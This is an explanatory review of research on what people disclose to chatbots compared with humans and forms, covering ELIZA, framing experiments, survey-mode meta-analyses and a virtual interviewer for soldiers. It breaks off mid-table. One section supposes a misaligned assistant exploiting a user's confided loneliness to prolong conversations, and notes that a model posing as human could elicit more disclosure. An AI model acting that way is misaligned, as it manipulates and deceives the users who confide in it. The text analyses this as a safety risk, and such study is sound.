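# What people tell chatbots: evidence on self-disclosure to conversational agents and what it means for safety

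## What is self-disclosure to a machine, and why does it matter for safety?

Self-disclosure means telling another party something personal about oneself. Psychologists have studied it mainly between people, but since the 1960s people have also confided in conversational agents, software that converses in text or speech. Some are chatbots that follow a prewritten script. Others are assistants built on large language models, programs that learn to compose replies by training on very large amounts of text. Users of either kind may mention a diagnosis, a debt or a troubled marriage.

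The company that runs a chatbot may keep the text of its conversations, which an employee or a thief may later read. The model itself may also come to pursue goals that nobody intended. If people tell machines things they would not tell a person, it matters a good deal who controls the machine and what the machine does with the information. Whether people do tell machines more is a separate empirical question, though people who discuss the danger often assume that they do.

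Cox (2025), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (conversational user interfaces, another name for conversational agents), counts thoughts, feelings and opinions as personal information, so a person can disclose a great deal without stating any fact that would fit in a database. Cox also lists less stress, self-reflection and support from others as potential benefits of disclosure.

### Breadth and depth

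The standard terms for describing self-disclosure come from social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor proposed in 1973 to explain how relationships develop. Disclosure has breadth, the range of topics it covers, and depth, how intimate it is. New acquaintances usually widen their range of topics first, because topics such as jobs and tastes are easier to talk about. They share painful memories later, if at all.

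Depth is a matter of degree, so anyone who wants to study it has to cut the scale somewhere. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, cut it into four levels for a test of how language models respond to confidences. A teacher talking about work could speak at any of them:

- Public information, which takes little self-disclosure: "I teach chemistry at a secondary school."
- Preferences, habits and personal characteristics: "I do my marking at five in the morning, before anyone else is up."
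- Personal meaning: "I went into teaching because one teacher took me seriously when nobody else did."
- Emotional vulnerability: "I cried in the store cupboard on Friday, and I'm frightened of going back."

Kwok and colleagues sort sentences by how much personal information they contain and how sensitive it is, whatever the subject. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* likewise describes the theory as placing deep emotions, especially negative ones such as fear or distress, in the innermost layer. Depth in this sense measures intimacy, which is a poor guide to how useful a sentence would be to a criminal. For example, the name of someone's bank is hardly intimate, but a criminal could use it.

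### ELIZA

The question of what people will tell a machine is nearly as old as the chatbot. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised it unintentionally with ELIZA. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he wanted a platform for research into human-machine conversation, a purpose the program's fame later obscured.

Weizenbaum's ELIZA program (1966) scanned a typed sentence for keywords and looked up the rules for the one it chose. One rule split the sentence into parts, and another put some of those parts back together inside a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA could find "you" and "me", take the words between them, and print "What makes you think I hate you". It would have handled any other word in place of "hate" the same way. If it found no keyword, it printed a remark with no content or went back to something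 the user had typed earlier.

The best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects a patient's statements back. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a psychiatrist may "assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". A patient who mentions a boat trip and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, and so continues to feel heard.

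In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) told an often-repeated story about the program. His secretary had watched him work on it for a long time and knew that it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, then turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* reports that some users refused to let Weizenbaum record their exchanges. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that users' sense of intimacy persisted after he explained how the program worked.

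These anecdotes are weaker evidence than people have taken them to be. Nobody knows what the secretary typed, or whether she would have told a friend the same. She asked her employer to leave the room, perhaps because the program seemed a good listener, or perhaps because nobody seemed to be listening once he was gone. Weizenbaum also told first-time users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist and to stay in that role, so some of what looked like confession may have been acting.

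### Rival predictions

In Cox's account, which also goes back to Altman and Taylor, people weigh what they might gain by disclosing against what they might lose, and the possible losses depend on how they think the listener will react. Predictions about disclosure to machines differ on whether a machine changes the possible gains or the possible losses.

On one view, talking to a machine makes disclosure less risky. Someone who admits to heavy drinking risks the listener's contempt. Psychologists call this worry fear of negative evaluation, and it leads to impression management, in which people shade their answers to look better to others. A user who believes that a program holds no opinion of anyone has less reason to worry or to shade their answers. *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* predicts that knowing the partner is not human can increase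 trust and comfort, and that people then disclose more because they do not fear judgement. Cox adds the "machine heuristic", a belief that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. This is a separate belief, since a person can consistently think that a chatbot will never judge them and that it will probably leak what they say.

The rival view is that people treat a computer socially, much as they would treat a person. Clifford Nass called this "computers are social actors". He and his co-workers held that people also apply the social rules of human interaction, such as politeness, to computers. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) stressed that people follow these rules mindlessly, even though they know the machine has no feelings. Reeves and Nass extended the claim to television and other new media in *The Media Equation*. The natural prediction for disclosure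 is that people will tell a machine about as much as they would tell a person in the same role, and with the same hesitations. For example, a man may tidy up his story even though he knows the program cannot think badly of him.

*Source orientation in human-computer interaction* (Sundar and Nass, 2000) compares two accounts of whom people respond to when they use a computer. They may treat the computer as an independent party, or they may have in mind an unseen programmer or an imagined person in another room. If the second account holds for disclosure, users could still fear being judged by the person they have in mind. That fear would be reasonable where a company's staff can read the log.

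People might also tell a machine less than they would tell a person, because it cannot understand them. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a model of intimacy in which closeness grows when a response makes the discloser feel understood, validated and cared for. A user who expects none of this from a program has less to gain by opening up. But the model depends on how responsive the partner seems, so a program with convincing replies could make people feel understood without understanding them, as ELIZA did to some extent by matching keywords.

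Annabell Ho, who ran an experiment on emotional disclosure to chatbots, wrote in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that existing theory gave no clear answer on whether such disclosure has better, worse or the same effects as disclosure to a person. Theory also doesn't settle whether people disclose more to a machine. Talking to a machine may well reduce both what people stand to lose by disclosing and what they stand to gain. If so, the answer should vary with the topic. People might find it easier to tell a machine about an embarrassing symptom that they merely need to note down, but they might not find it easier to talk about grief, since a grieving person often talks in order to have somebody understand.

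A framing study is the most direct test. Every participant meets the same partner, but the experimenter tells some that it is a human and others that it is a machine. Some experiments with virtual humans, which are animated on-screen characters that talk with a person, use this design. If the label alone changes what people disclose, they are not simply following social rules regardless of what they believe. A finding of no difference would give the social view some support, but it could also mean that people had both less to lose and less to gain by disclosing to a machine, and the two effects cancelled out.

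### What researchers measure

"More disclosure" can refer to at least five quantities, and a study that finds an increase in one does not necessarily show that the others increased. Suppose a man who drinks a bottle of wine a night is about to talk to a health chatbot.

Researchers can use a questionnaire to ask someone beforehand how willing they would be to discuss their drinking with a chatbot. Stated willingness is easy to collect, and researchers can ask about situations that would be awkward to stage. But people are bad at predicting their own behaviour, and a question about privacy may make them more cautious in their answers than they would be twenty minutes into a conversation.

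After the conversation, participants can rate how intimate it was, say from one to seven. Their ratings can reflect how hard something was to share, which outsiders cannot see. But a remark that is easy for one person may be very hard for another, so ratings from different people are hard to compare. Participants who know they were talking to a machine may also be rating the conversation relative to what they think people normally tell machines.

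Researchers can instead score the transcript. *Personally speaking* uses a rating scale for individual disclosures, along with word counts and LIWC, a program that scores text for features such as "I" statements, analytical language and "authenticity". Talkative people have higher word counts even if they disclose little. The authenticity score is based on patterns of wording, so researchers can't use it to tell whether a statement is true.

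Kwok and colleagues use a language model to rate the informational, cognitive and emotional disclosure in each utterance as absent, low or high. An utterance with none of the three goes to the first level of depth, one with only low ratings to the second, one with a single high rating to the third, and one with two or three high ratings to the fourth. The rule is explicit, but the result still depends on which model is the judge. Kwok and colleagues had a program write sentences for each level and revise them until the judge accepted them or the attempts ran out. With Phi-4 as judge, 93.2% of the sentences matched the intended level; with GPT-4.1, 88.4% did. The gap was widest at the shallowest level, 100% against 88.5%. Each judge's feedback shaped the sentences it went on to score, so these figures do not measure agreement between the judges. Kwok and colleagues still take them as a sign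 that the judges may not be interchangeable, in which case two studies that report "depth" may be measuring it differently.

A count of personal facts (his age, his town, his job, the wine) looks more reliable, but it gives every fact the same weight, so ten favourite films outscore one diagnosis. It also leaves out attribute inference, which means working out facts about a person that the person did not state.

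None of these four measures would detect a false answer if he typed "two glasses". To catch one, researchers need an outside record, such as a blood test or a medical file, or a task in which they already know what the participant did. They can therefore check only facts that leave a trace, and no record would show whether he is as frightened about his health as he claims.

Which measure of self-disclosure matters depends on the concern. A therapist may care most about depth. A fraudster wants accurate facts and has little use for a long, heartfelt conversation that contains none. A blackmailer would want some depth and some accurate facts.

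### Compromised and misaligned assistants

An assistant is compromised when its operator, instructions, software or stored records are in the hands of someone acting against the user. The operator, who runs the chatbot, writes its system prompt, the standing instructions that the user does not normally see. A dishonest operator could use these instructions to steer conversations towards salaries and passwords. In other cases, the operator is honest but a thief copies the records. The model may be working as its developers designed it in both cases.

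In a misaligned assistant, the model itself pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. For example, training might leave a model with a strong tendency to keep people talking, and it might do this by exploiting the loneliness a user had confided to it. This could happen without anyone breaking into the system or anyone at the company wanting it.

Compromised and misaligned assistants call for different remedies. Encrypting conversations and deleting them promptly can hinder a thief, and the law can punish a dishonest operator. These measures do little about a misaligned model, which has to process the user's words to answer, so developers must rely on training, testing and monitoring. An assistant can be both compromised and misaligned. The first definition is also imprecise, because an operator who uses what people confide to sell them things may be breaking no law, and reasonable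 people will disagree about whether that is "acting against the user".

### From a confidence to a harm

For a confidence to hurt the person who made it, four things have to happen. The person tells the machine something. The system keeps it, or infers something further from it. A hostile party gains access. That party then uses it. With T, K, A and U for these four links, the chance of harm by this route is

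P(harm) = P(T) × P(K given T) × P(A given T and K) × P(U given T, K and A).

Experiments on disclosure bear only on the first factor. If a chatbot gets people to disclose twice as much but nobody can get at the conversations, the product of the factors is still zero. People may also tell a chatbot no more than they would tell a doctor and still run a larger risk, if the chatbot's records are easier to steal.

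ELIZA had the first link and very little of the second. It discarded each input, except for a few that it kept for use later in the same conversation. Weizenbaum regarded this as a defect. He argued that a program that really understood people would have to draw valid conclusions from what they told it, and so would need to store selected parts of it. He wanted ELIZA to build a model of the person using it. If a man said that he was not married and later spoke of his wife, the program should tentatively infer that he was widowed or divorced. Weizenbaum did warn that an illusion of understanding might lead people to trust a machine's judgement, but he did not mention leaks in that discussion. He wanted a more useful conversational partner, and the same capacity would supply the second link of the chain.

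In some cases, several links happen at once. A dishonest operator who reads along as the user types needs no archive or break-in, so the third factor equals one. With a misaligned assistant, the model is the hostile party, and the user gives it access by typing. Only the fourth link is then uncertain, and it depends on what such a model could do with the information and whether it would have any reason to do it.

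## Do people tell a machine more than they tell a person?

Several experiments have compared what people disclose to a machine with what they disclose to a person, and their results conflict. The idea that people confide more readily in machines is based in large part on a 2014 experiment that mainly measured people's fear of being judged. Most of the other experiments found that people told a machine about as much as they told a person, or less.

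### An interviewer with and without an audience

For *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a spoken interview with SimSensei, a virtual human built for mental health screening. The interview began with easy questions, such as where the participant was from, then covered symptoms such as poor sleep, and finished with happier subjects. SimSensei could nod, smile and express sympathy.

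Gratch and colleagues wanted to separate two reasons people hold back, which are "mere presence", the effect of having somebody else in the room, and "mere belief", the effect of thinking that somebody is listening and judging at that moment. They cite a survey technique in which an interviewer asks a question aloud and the respondent writes the answer on a sheet and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know that somebody will open the envelope later. An audience at the moment of answering seems to inhibit people more than a later reader does.

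In the 2014 experiment, every participant sat alone with the virtual human, so the groups did not differ in who was in the room. The experimenter told some participants that the virtual human used artificial intelligence. The others heard that she was "like a puppet", and that a colleague in another room would see and hear them and choose her lines from a prerecorded set. Regardless of what participants were told, either a program or a hidden person (a "Wizard of Oz" setup) actually controlled her. This gave four groups, including one in which people believed they were talking to a program while a person listened.

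After the interview, participants rated statements about how much they had feared the interviewer's judgement, with higher scores meaning more fear. Those who expected a computer averaged 16.54, and those who expected a human operator averaged 18.61. On a separate questionnaire for impression management, the two groups averaged 56.29 and 59.76 respectively. Whether a hidden person or a program actually ran the virtual human made no detectable difference to fear, which averaged 17.19 with the person and 17.95 with the program. However, participants found the virtual human easier to use when a person ran it.

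People's fear therefore depended on what they believed, whether or not it was true. This matters when an assistant is compromised, because users who feel unobserved will relax even if someone is watching.

### The size of the effect

Gratch and colleagues give the difference in fear as d = 0.75, but the other numbers in their paper imply a value of about half that. The statistic d is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so 0.75 would be a substantial effect, while half that would be between small and medium.

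The fear scores came from 134 people, or roughly 67 in each group. The standard errors were 0.69 for the computer group and 0.63 for the human group. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, so the standard deviations must have been about 0.69 × √67 = 5.6 and 0.63 × √67 = 5.2. Taking 5.4 as a typical value,

d ≈ (18.61 − 16.54) / 5.4 ≈ 0.38.

The F value, which comes from the significance test, leads to the same place. For two groups of similar size,

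d ≈ 2 × √(F / degrees of freedom) = 2 × √(4.90 / 130) ≈ 0.39.

The averages and standard errors also give an F of 4.9, as the paper reports, whereas a d of 0.75 would need an F of about 18. The same formula gives 0.30 and 0.52 for the paper's two results on ease of use, which match the printed values. The 0.75 is almost certainly an error, and the effect on fear was about 0.4.

An effect of 0.39 means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who expected a computer would report less fear about 61% of the time. The figure would be 70% for an effect of 0.75 and 50% for no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.39 estimate runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.73, so the true effect could be trivial or quite large.

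The exclusions from the sample are a further problem. Gratch and colleagues dropped 21 sessions in which the hidden operator had found out what the participant believed. They also asked everyone afterwards whether a computer or a human had controlled the interviewer, and dropped those who answered wrongly. These two steps reduced the sample from 239 to 154. By subtraction, about 64 people failed the check, or 29% of those who remained after the first step. The researchers dropped another nine sessions because the system had failed, and eleven people did not complete the fear questionnaire.

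Dropping people who did not believe the cover story is reasonable if the aim is to learn what the belief does. But random assignment makes the groups comparable only at the start, and participants formed their beliefs during the interview. Someone who expected a human operator but got clumsy replies may have decided that the system was automated. Those who still believed a stranger was watching could have been more anxious to begin with, in which case the exclusions would exaggerate the effect, but the exclusions could also understate it. If the 64 excluded participants had been split evenly between the groups and had shown no difference in fear, keeping them would have cut the effect from 0.39 to about 0.27.

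Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of disclosure, only participants' own reports. A companion journal paper by Lucas and others partly fills that gap. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, an outside observer rated each person's willingness to disclose, based on their responses to sensitive questions such as "How close are you to your family?" Those who believed that only a computer was involved were rated more willing. They also showed more intense sadness on their faces, according to an analysis of the video recordings.

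The companion paper is the best evidence that the belief changed behaviour as well as feelings. But it is hardly a second experiment, because it seems to draw on the same interviews as Gratch and colleagues. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Dr. Gale Lucas's Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company* (2025) quotes remarks from the companion paper's participants that also appear in Gratch and colleagues. An observer's rating of openness also doesn't show whether people revealed more facts or more accurate ones.

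One participant who had heard about the operator complained afterwards, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." The remark supports the idea that merely believing a person is there makes people disclose less. But the human-operator condition was unlike an ordinary conversation, because a stranger watched participants through a screen and replied with stock phrases in somebody else's voice.

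### One partner, two labels

Other framing studies have used text, where it is easier to change the label and nothing else. Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) had every participant chat with a person but told some that it was a chatbot. They asked half to talk about their feelings on something that worried them and half to describe their schedule for the day. The sample was 98 people, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*. Ho wrote in Public Health Post that participants disclosed just as much to the supposed chatbot. Those who talked about their feelings also felt better and more understood than those who described their schedules, and the difference was the same whether they thought they were talking to a chatbot or a person.

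The result fits the view that people respond socially to computers, but it does not rule out an effect as large as the one Gratch and colleagues found. With about 49 people under each label, an experiment has only an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. Ho's next experiment, reported in *Understanding the impact of conversational AI on supportive interactions* (2018), varied both the label and whether the partner's replies were validating. People's immediate reactions depended only on the replies, but their disclosure varied with whether they thought the partner was a person or a machine.

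In a small experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues, people said more to a chatbot when it was introduced as human. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 22 adults each talked to two copies of one scripted chatbot about topics such as health, work and personal goals. The researchers introduced one copy as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named Sam. People wrote longer answers to Sam, thought they had disclosed more to Sam and found that conversation more comforting. However, they rated D12 as slightly friendlier, and their answers to it contained more emotional language.

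Most of the 22 participants suspected that both partners were chatbots. Laban concludes that the introduction changed how people behaved even if they didn't believe it. This is possible, and Nass and Moon would have predicted much the same. But each participant met both partners in turn and could easily have guessed that the researchers expected Sam to get the fuller answers. The check that Gratch and colleagues used would have removed most of this sample. Their experiment estimates the effect of believing a label, while this one estimates the effect of only hearing it.

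*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with a language model. The test used a text version of the "Fast Friends" procedure, in which two strangers answer increasingly personal questions and read each other's answers. The participants were German university students, and their partners' answers were collected in advance. Six sets came from students who had answered the same questions in a laboratory, and six came from PaLM 2, a Google model, which had created six student characters and answered as them.

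In one part of their research, Kleinert and colleagues had 334 people answer questions on subjects such as their most treasured memory. They varied both the real source of the partner's answers and whether the partner was labelled as an AI or a human. Participants who thought they were writing to an AI wrote 182 words on average, compared with 198 for those who thought they were writing to a human. Kleinert and colleagues also used LIWC to score how much of the text consisted of words about the self, emotions and other people. The scores were nearly identical, at about 34.1 for both labels. Because the score is relative to length, participants who wrote 8% fewer words also said about 8% less in total, which is a real but slight difference.

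Participants disclosed slightly more when the answers they read really came from a model. Among those who believed their partner was human, people who read PaLM 2's answers scored 34.8 for self-disclosure, against 33.3 for people who read the students' answers. The model's characters had disclosed more about themselves, and participants seem to have responded in kind. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049) in an exploratory analysis, so it needs replicating. If it holds up, a model's words can draw out slightly more than a person's, while an AI label makes people write slightly less. A model posing as a person would then benefit from the first effect and avoid the second.

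### A person in the room

Participants in a framing study never meet a person face to face, so such a study gives little evidence of how a chatbot compares with a friend or a doctor in person. *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech* (Laban, George and colleagues, 2020) compared partners that really were different. In three experiments with 26, 27 and 61 people, each participant answered questions from a human experimenter, a small humanoid robot called NAO and a Google Nest Mini smart speaker. The topics included money, work, family and, in the largest experiment, physical and mental health. All three partners used the same script, and the experimenter secretly controlled both machines.

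People said more to the human. In the largest experiment, they spoke an average of 127 words per answer to him, 86 to the robot and 85 to the speaker. In the second experiment, the figures were 89, 46 and 47. The smallest experiment showed a similar pattern, with 132, 97 and 90 words, but with 26 participants the difference could have been due to chance. Participants also rated their disclosure highest with the human, but these ratings did not always match the word counts. In the second experiment, they said about half as much to the robot as to the human, yet rated their disclosure almost the same, at 3.9 and 4.1 on a seven-point scale.

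Participants were told beforehand that the machines ran by themselves and that the experimenter would not actively listen to those conversations. They still did not disclose more to the machines, at least on these subjects, as they should have if the belief that somebody is listening were the main thing holding people back. It is less clear that people held anything back from the machines. The experimenter nodded naturally while they spoke to him, and people may feel that they owe a human a fuller answer. The same man was also the human partner in all three experiments, so he may account for some of the difference.

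Chiang, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics*, reanalysed these recordings to see whether people talked about different things to different partners. They used software to group the answers by meaning, which produced three themes for each experiment. No theme went disproportionately to one partner, by the usual statistical test. In the largest experiment, 33% of answers about balancing study and social life went to the human, 34% to the robot and 33% to the speaker.

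This is weaker evidence of equal candour than it sounds, because the questions determined most of the themes. For example, students asked about money would talk about money whether the interviewer was a person or a machine. The groups of answers were also so broad that a painful answer and a bland one on the same subject could easily be put together. The analysis does suggest that people who spoke fewer words to a machine still talked about the same subjects.

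Yokotani, Takagi and Wakashima (2018), in *Advantages of Virtual Agents over Clinical Psychologists during Comprehensive Mental Health Interviews*, asked about much more sensitive topics. Each of 55 Japanese students had two mental health interviews, one with a virtual agent and one with a clinical psychologist who had over ten years' experience. Half of the students met the agent first. The students felt far more rapport with the psychologist. They also told him more about past depression and about anxiety, especially social anxiety, and gave him more detail.

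In four cases involving eating disorders, however, people disclosed more to the agent than to the psychologist. One woman told the agent that her periods had stopped but did not tell the psychologist. Another told the agent that she binged more than twice a week but told the psychologist that she had binged once in six months. A man gave the agent a weight below 51 kg and the psychologist a weight above 52 kg.

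Such pairs of answers are unusually informative because the two statements about bingeing can hardly both be true. They suggest that some people soften their answers for a human listener and give a machine the more embarrassing version. But the agent looked female and the psychologist was a man, which Yokotani and colleagues think may have made it easier to mention menstruation and body shape to the agent. The two also used different standard sets of interview questions, and the psychologist's interview was longer and more thorough, which could account for some of the extra symptoms he heard about. These cases show that the pattern can occur, but four people are too few to show how common it is.

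### Less fear and less trust

People may fear a machine's judgement less but also trust it less, which could explain why they do not generally tell it more than they tell a person. *Digital Confessions* (Croes et al., 2024) measured both fear of judgement and trust in an experiment with 286 people. It compared human and chatbot conditions, with either a more or a less empathetic partner in each. Participants feared judgement less with the chatbot and trusted the human more, but rated their own disclosures as equally intimate in the two conditions.

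Unlike the experiment by Ho, Hancock and Miner, this one was large enough for a null result to be fairly informative. If the participants were divided evenly, it had about a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 on intimacy. Croes and colleagues take the result as support for the view that people treat computers as social actors. That view fits poorly with their other findings, because people who responded to a chatbot just as they do to a human would presumably fear and trust both equally.

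How anonymous people felt was the only factor that directly affected how intimate their disclosures were. Neither fear nor trust had a direct effect, so the data don't really show that lower fear and lower trust cancelled each other out. Chatbots may have a reputation as confidants partly because people often use them without giving their names, which they could also do with a stranger on a helpline.

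In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) found that people were less willing to disclose to a chatbot than to a doctor in an imagined mental health consultation, where a machine might be expected to have a clear advantage. The consultation, presented to 373 people, ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Some people imagined a doctor in the same room, while others saw a screenshot of the conversation with either a doctor or a chatbot called MindGuideBot. The wording was the same for everybody. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 for the doctor in the room, 4.23 for the doctor on the screen and 3.85 for the chatbot. People also felt no less inhibited with the chatbot than with either doctor.

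The comparison between the two screenshots is the cleaner test because only the partner's identity changed, and there the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. However, many participants do not seem to have noticed whether the partner was a doctor or a chatbot. When asked whether they had chatted with a machine, those who saw the doctor on the screen agreed almost as strongly as those who saw the chatbot, with averages of 5.12 and 5.92 out of 7. The clear result is therefore that people expect they would sooner tell a doctor face to face than type to a chatbot, and this mixes the effect of the machine with the effect of the screen. The experiment measured only what people expected they would do, and no participant actually disclosed a hallucination.

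### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in so many ways that some disagreement was to be expected.

| Experiment | The human side of the comparison | Measure | Result for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratch and colleagues | Supposed operator watching from another room | Fear of judgement | Less fear |
| Ho, Hancock and Miner | Chat partner with a human label | Amount disclosed | No difference |
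| Warren-Smith and colleagues | Chatbot introduced as Sam | Words written | Fewer words |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Written answers with a human label | Words written; rate of disclosing language | Fewer words; same rate |
| Laban and colleagues | Experimenter in the room | Words spoken | Fewer words in two experiments of three |
| Yokotani and colleagues | Psychologist in the room | Symptoms reported | Fewer for mood and anxiety; more for eating in four cases |
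| Croes and colleagues | Human conversation partner | Self-rated intimacy | No difference |
| Alsaad and colleagues | Imagined doctor in the room | Stated willingness | Less willing |

What the human could offer probably explains much of the difference between these studies. The hidden operator in the 2014 experiment could judge participants, but she could not comfort them in her own words, and they never saw her face. Taking her away removed the risk of being judged and very little else. The psychologist in Japan could judge people too, but he could also understand them and recommend treatment. A machine that replaces him removes those benefits along with the risk of being judged, and which matters more will vary from person to person. This explanation fits the results, but it remains a conjecture because none of the experiments was designed to test it against others.

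The topic should also matter. Pickard and colleagues (2016), whom Cox cites, asked whether self-disclosure is easier with humans or with avatars "and under what conditions". Fear of judgement can hold people back only when they might be judged for their answers, which is unlikely with questions about hobbies or working hours. This would explain why the virtual human did well in a clinical interview while the robot did badly with students discussing their finances. It does not explain Alsaad and colleagues' result, since few admissions carry more stigma than hearing voices. People may feel that such a serious admission is worth making only to somebody who can do something about it.

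Some of the conflict disappears when the measures are considered separately. People reported less fear of judgement with a machine in both experiments that asked about it directly, but they also used fewer words with a machine in most of the experiments that counted them. These findings are compatible, because someone might give a chatbot a short, correct answer about their drinking without embarrassment, and a word count would record this as less disclosure. None of the experiments checked answers against an outside record, so their only evidence for the common claim that people are more honest with machines is a questionnaire about impression management and a few contradictory answers in Japan.

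The date of an experiment is harder to allow for. In 2014 few people had held a conversation with a computer, and participants may have imagined a device that processed their words and then forgot them. Participants in 2024 or later had probably used a capable chatbot or heard warnings about what happens to the data. Because attitudes can shift in this way, Kleinert and colleagues collected the data for all their conditions over the same few months. Even so, their model's answers date from February 2024, and they describe the software as outdated. Newer models hold much better conversations, which could give people more reason to confide in them, but an experiment with prewritten answers cannot test whether people do confide more.

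Nobody appears to have published a pooled estimate of how much more or less people disclose to a conversational agent than to a person. *Self-Disclosure and AI Conversational Agents in Healthcare Contexts* brings together 21 quantitative studies, but it covers only healthcare and uses the studies to propose a general model of disclosure to AI. An average over the experiments in the table would be of little use because it would combine fear scores, word counts and guesses about an imaginary consultation. It would also hide the pattern among Yokotani's students, who told the machine less about their anxiety, while a few told it more about what they ate.

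## Do people tell a chatbot more than they put in a form?

A chatbot has less to offer over a form than over a doctor, because somebody who fills in a form alone already has no interviewer to embarrass them. But a chatbot can add rapport, the sense of being on good terms with whoever is asking, and it can ask follow-up questions that bring out things people would not have thought to write down. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, argue that researchers used to have to choose between the anonymity of a form and the rapport of a human interviewer. They suggest that a virtual human can offer both.

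A conversational manner could also backfire, because users may start to worry again about what a chatbot thinks of them if it seems enough like a person. Schick, Feine and colleagues (2022), in *Validity of Chatbot Use for Mental Health Assessment*, cite experiments in which people gave more flattering answers to sensitive questions when the chatbot was more human-like or better at conversation, but not when it was plainer. If people tell chatbots no more than they put in forms, those who confide in chatbots are probably responding to the absence of a human listener, and the conversation itself adds little.

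### From paper to screen

Computers have interviewed people about their health since the 1960s. Lucas and colleagues cite a 1968 paper by Slack and Van Cura as early evidence that people are more open with a computer than with a human interviewer. They also describe a 1973 study by Greist and others, in which people who answered questions about suicidal thoughts on a computer preferred it to the traditional method and gave more honest answers. Weisband and Kiesler reviewed research on computer forms in a 1996 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. According to Lucas and colleagues, computers helped most when people were disclosing things that were illegal, unethical or stigmatised.

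Replacing a human interviewer with a computer both removes the interviewer and moves the questions to a screen. Removing the interviewer has a fairly clear effect. In a 2007 review by Tourangeau and Yan, people reported illicit drug use about 1.3 times as often when they filled in the survey themselves as when an interviewer asked the questions. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, isolated the effect of the screen by comparing only paper and computer surveys that people filled in themselves.

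Gnambs and Kaspar gathered 460 comparisons from 48 samples, with more than 125,000 people. The questions covered drug use, sex, crime, and experiences such as abuse or a suicide attempt. For each comparison, they divided the share of people who reported something on a computer by the share who reported it on paper. The average ratio was 1.19, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 1.3, so if 10% of people report a behaviour on paper, about 12% will report it on a computer. The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour and 1.17 for drug use, while the differences for crime and victimisation could have been due to chance.

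In the American samples, the computer's advantage varied over the years, with the estimated ratio falling from 1.25 in 1995 to 1.08 in 2000, then rising to 1.19 in 2005. Gnambs and Kaspar suggest that computers lost their novelty during the 1990s and that the spread of web surveys may explain the later rise. But the estimates depend on the model. In one that also allowed for how researchers ran each survey, the estimate for 2000 was 0.93, which would mean slightly fewer admissions on a computer. The newest data are from 2010, so we can learn little from them about people who have grown up with phones and chatbots.

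For a survey in 2008, the model predicted a higher ratio when people answered alone (1.61) than when others were taking the survey alongside them (1.18), presumably because a classmate might see the screen. It also predicted a higher ratio for very sensitive behaviours, such as using heroin (1.63), than for milder ones, such as smoking (1.43). But Gnambs and Kaspar left out every study in which researchers could link the answers to a named person, because earlier work suggested that the advantage disappears when people can be identified. Many people who use a chatbot are logged in to an account, so the advantage may not apply to them.

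Questionnaires about personality and symptoms show no such advantage. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*, another meta-analysis, compared computer and paper versions of scales for social desirability, personality and psychological problems, and found an overall effect of 0.01, practically zero. Rutherford, Costa and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of patients' reports about their own health and reached the conclusion in their title, *Mode of administration does not cause bias in patient-reported outcome results*. These results are compatible with Gnambs and Kaspar's, possibly because ticking "yes" to heroin is more of an admission than rating one's nervousness four out of five. If so, we should expect only small differences when a chatbot administers a symptom questionnaire.

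More admissions also don't necessarily mean more accurate answers. Gnambs and Kaspar call the assumption that "more is better" mostly untested, though the few checks they found support it. For example, van Griensven and others checked young people's reports of drug use against biological tests and found them more accurate on a computer than on paper. But Lelkes and others found that anonymity led people to report more undesirable behaviour and made their reports less accurate, perhaps because people who can't be held to account take less care.

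### Soldiers and a virtual interviewer

The best-known comparison of a virtual human with a form involved soldiers who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. The US military gives returning troops a questionnaire, the Post-Deployment Health Assessment, with three yes-or-no questions on the main symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which are unwanted memories, avoidance and being constantly on edge. The answers go into the soldier's medical record, and many soldiers fear they could lose a posting or a security clearance if they answer "yes".

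In 2013 Lucas and colleagues recruited 29 members of the Colorado National Guard and got permission to see their official answers. Within two days before or after completing the official form, each soldier answered the same three PTSD questions on a computer, alone in a room and under a code number. A virtual human then interviewed them aloud, with nods and expressions of sympathy, much as in Gratch and colleagues' 2014 experiment. It asked the three questions during the part about symptoms and could ask the soldiers to say more. Two coders classified the spoken replies as "yes" or "no" and agreed in every case.

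The table shows the average number of symptoms, out of three, that people reported in this study and in a later one.

| Participants | Official form | Anonymous form | Virtual human |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study (24 people) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
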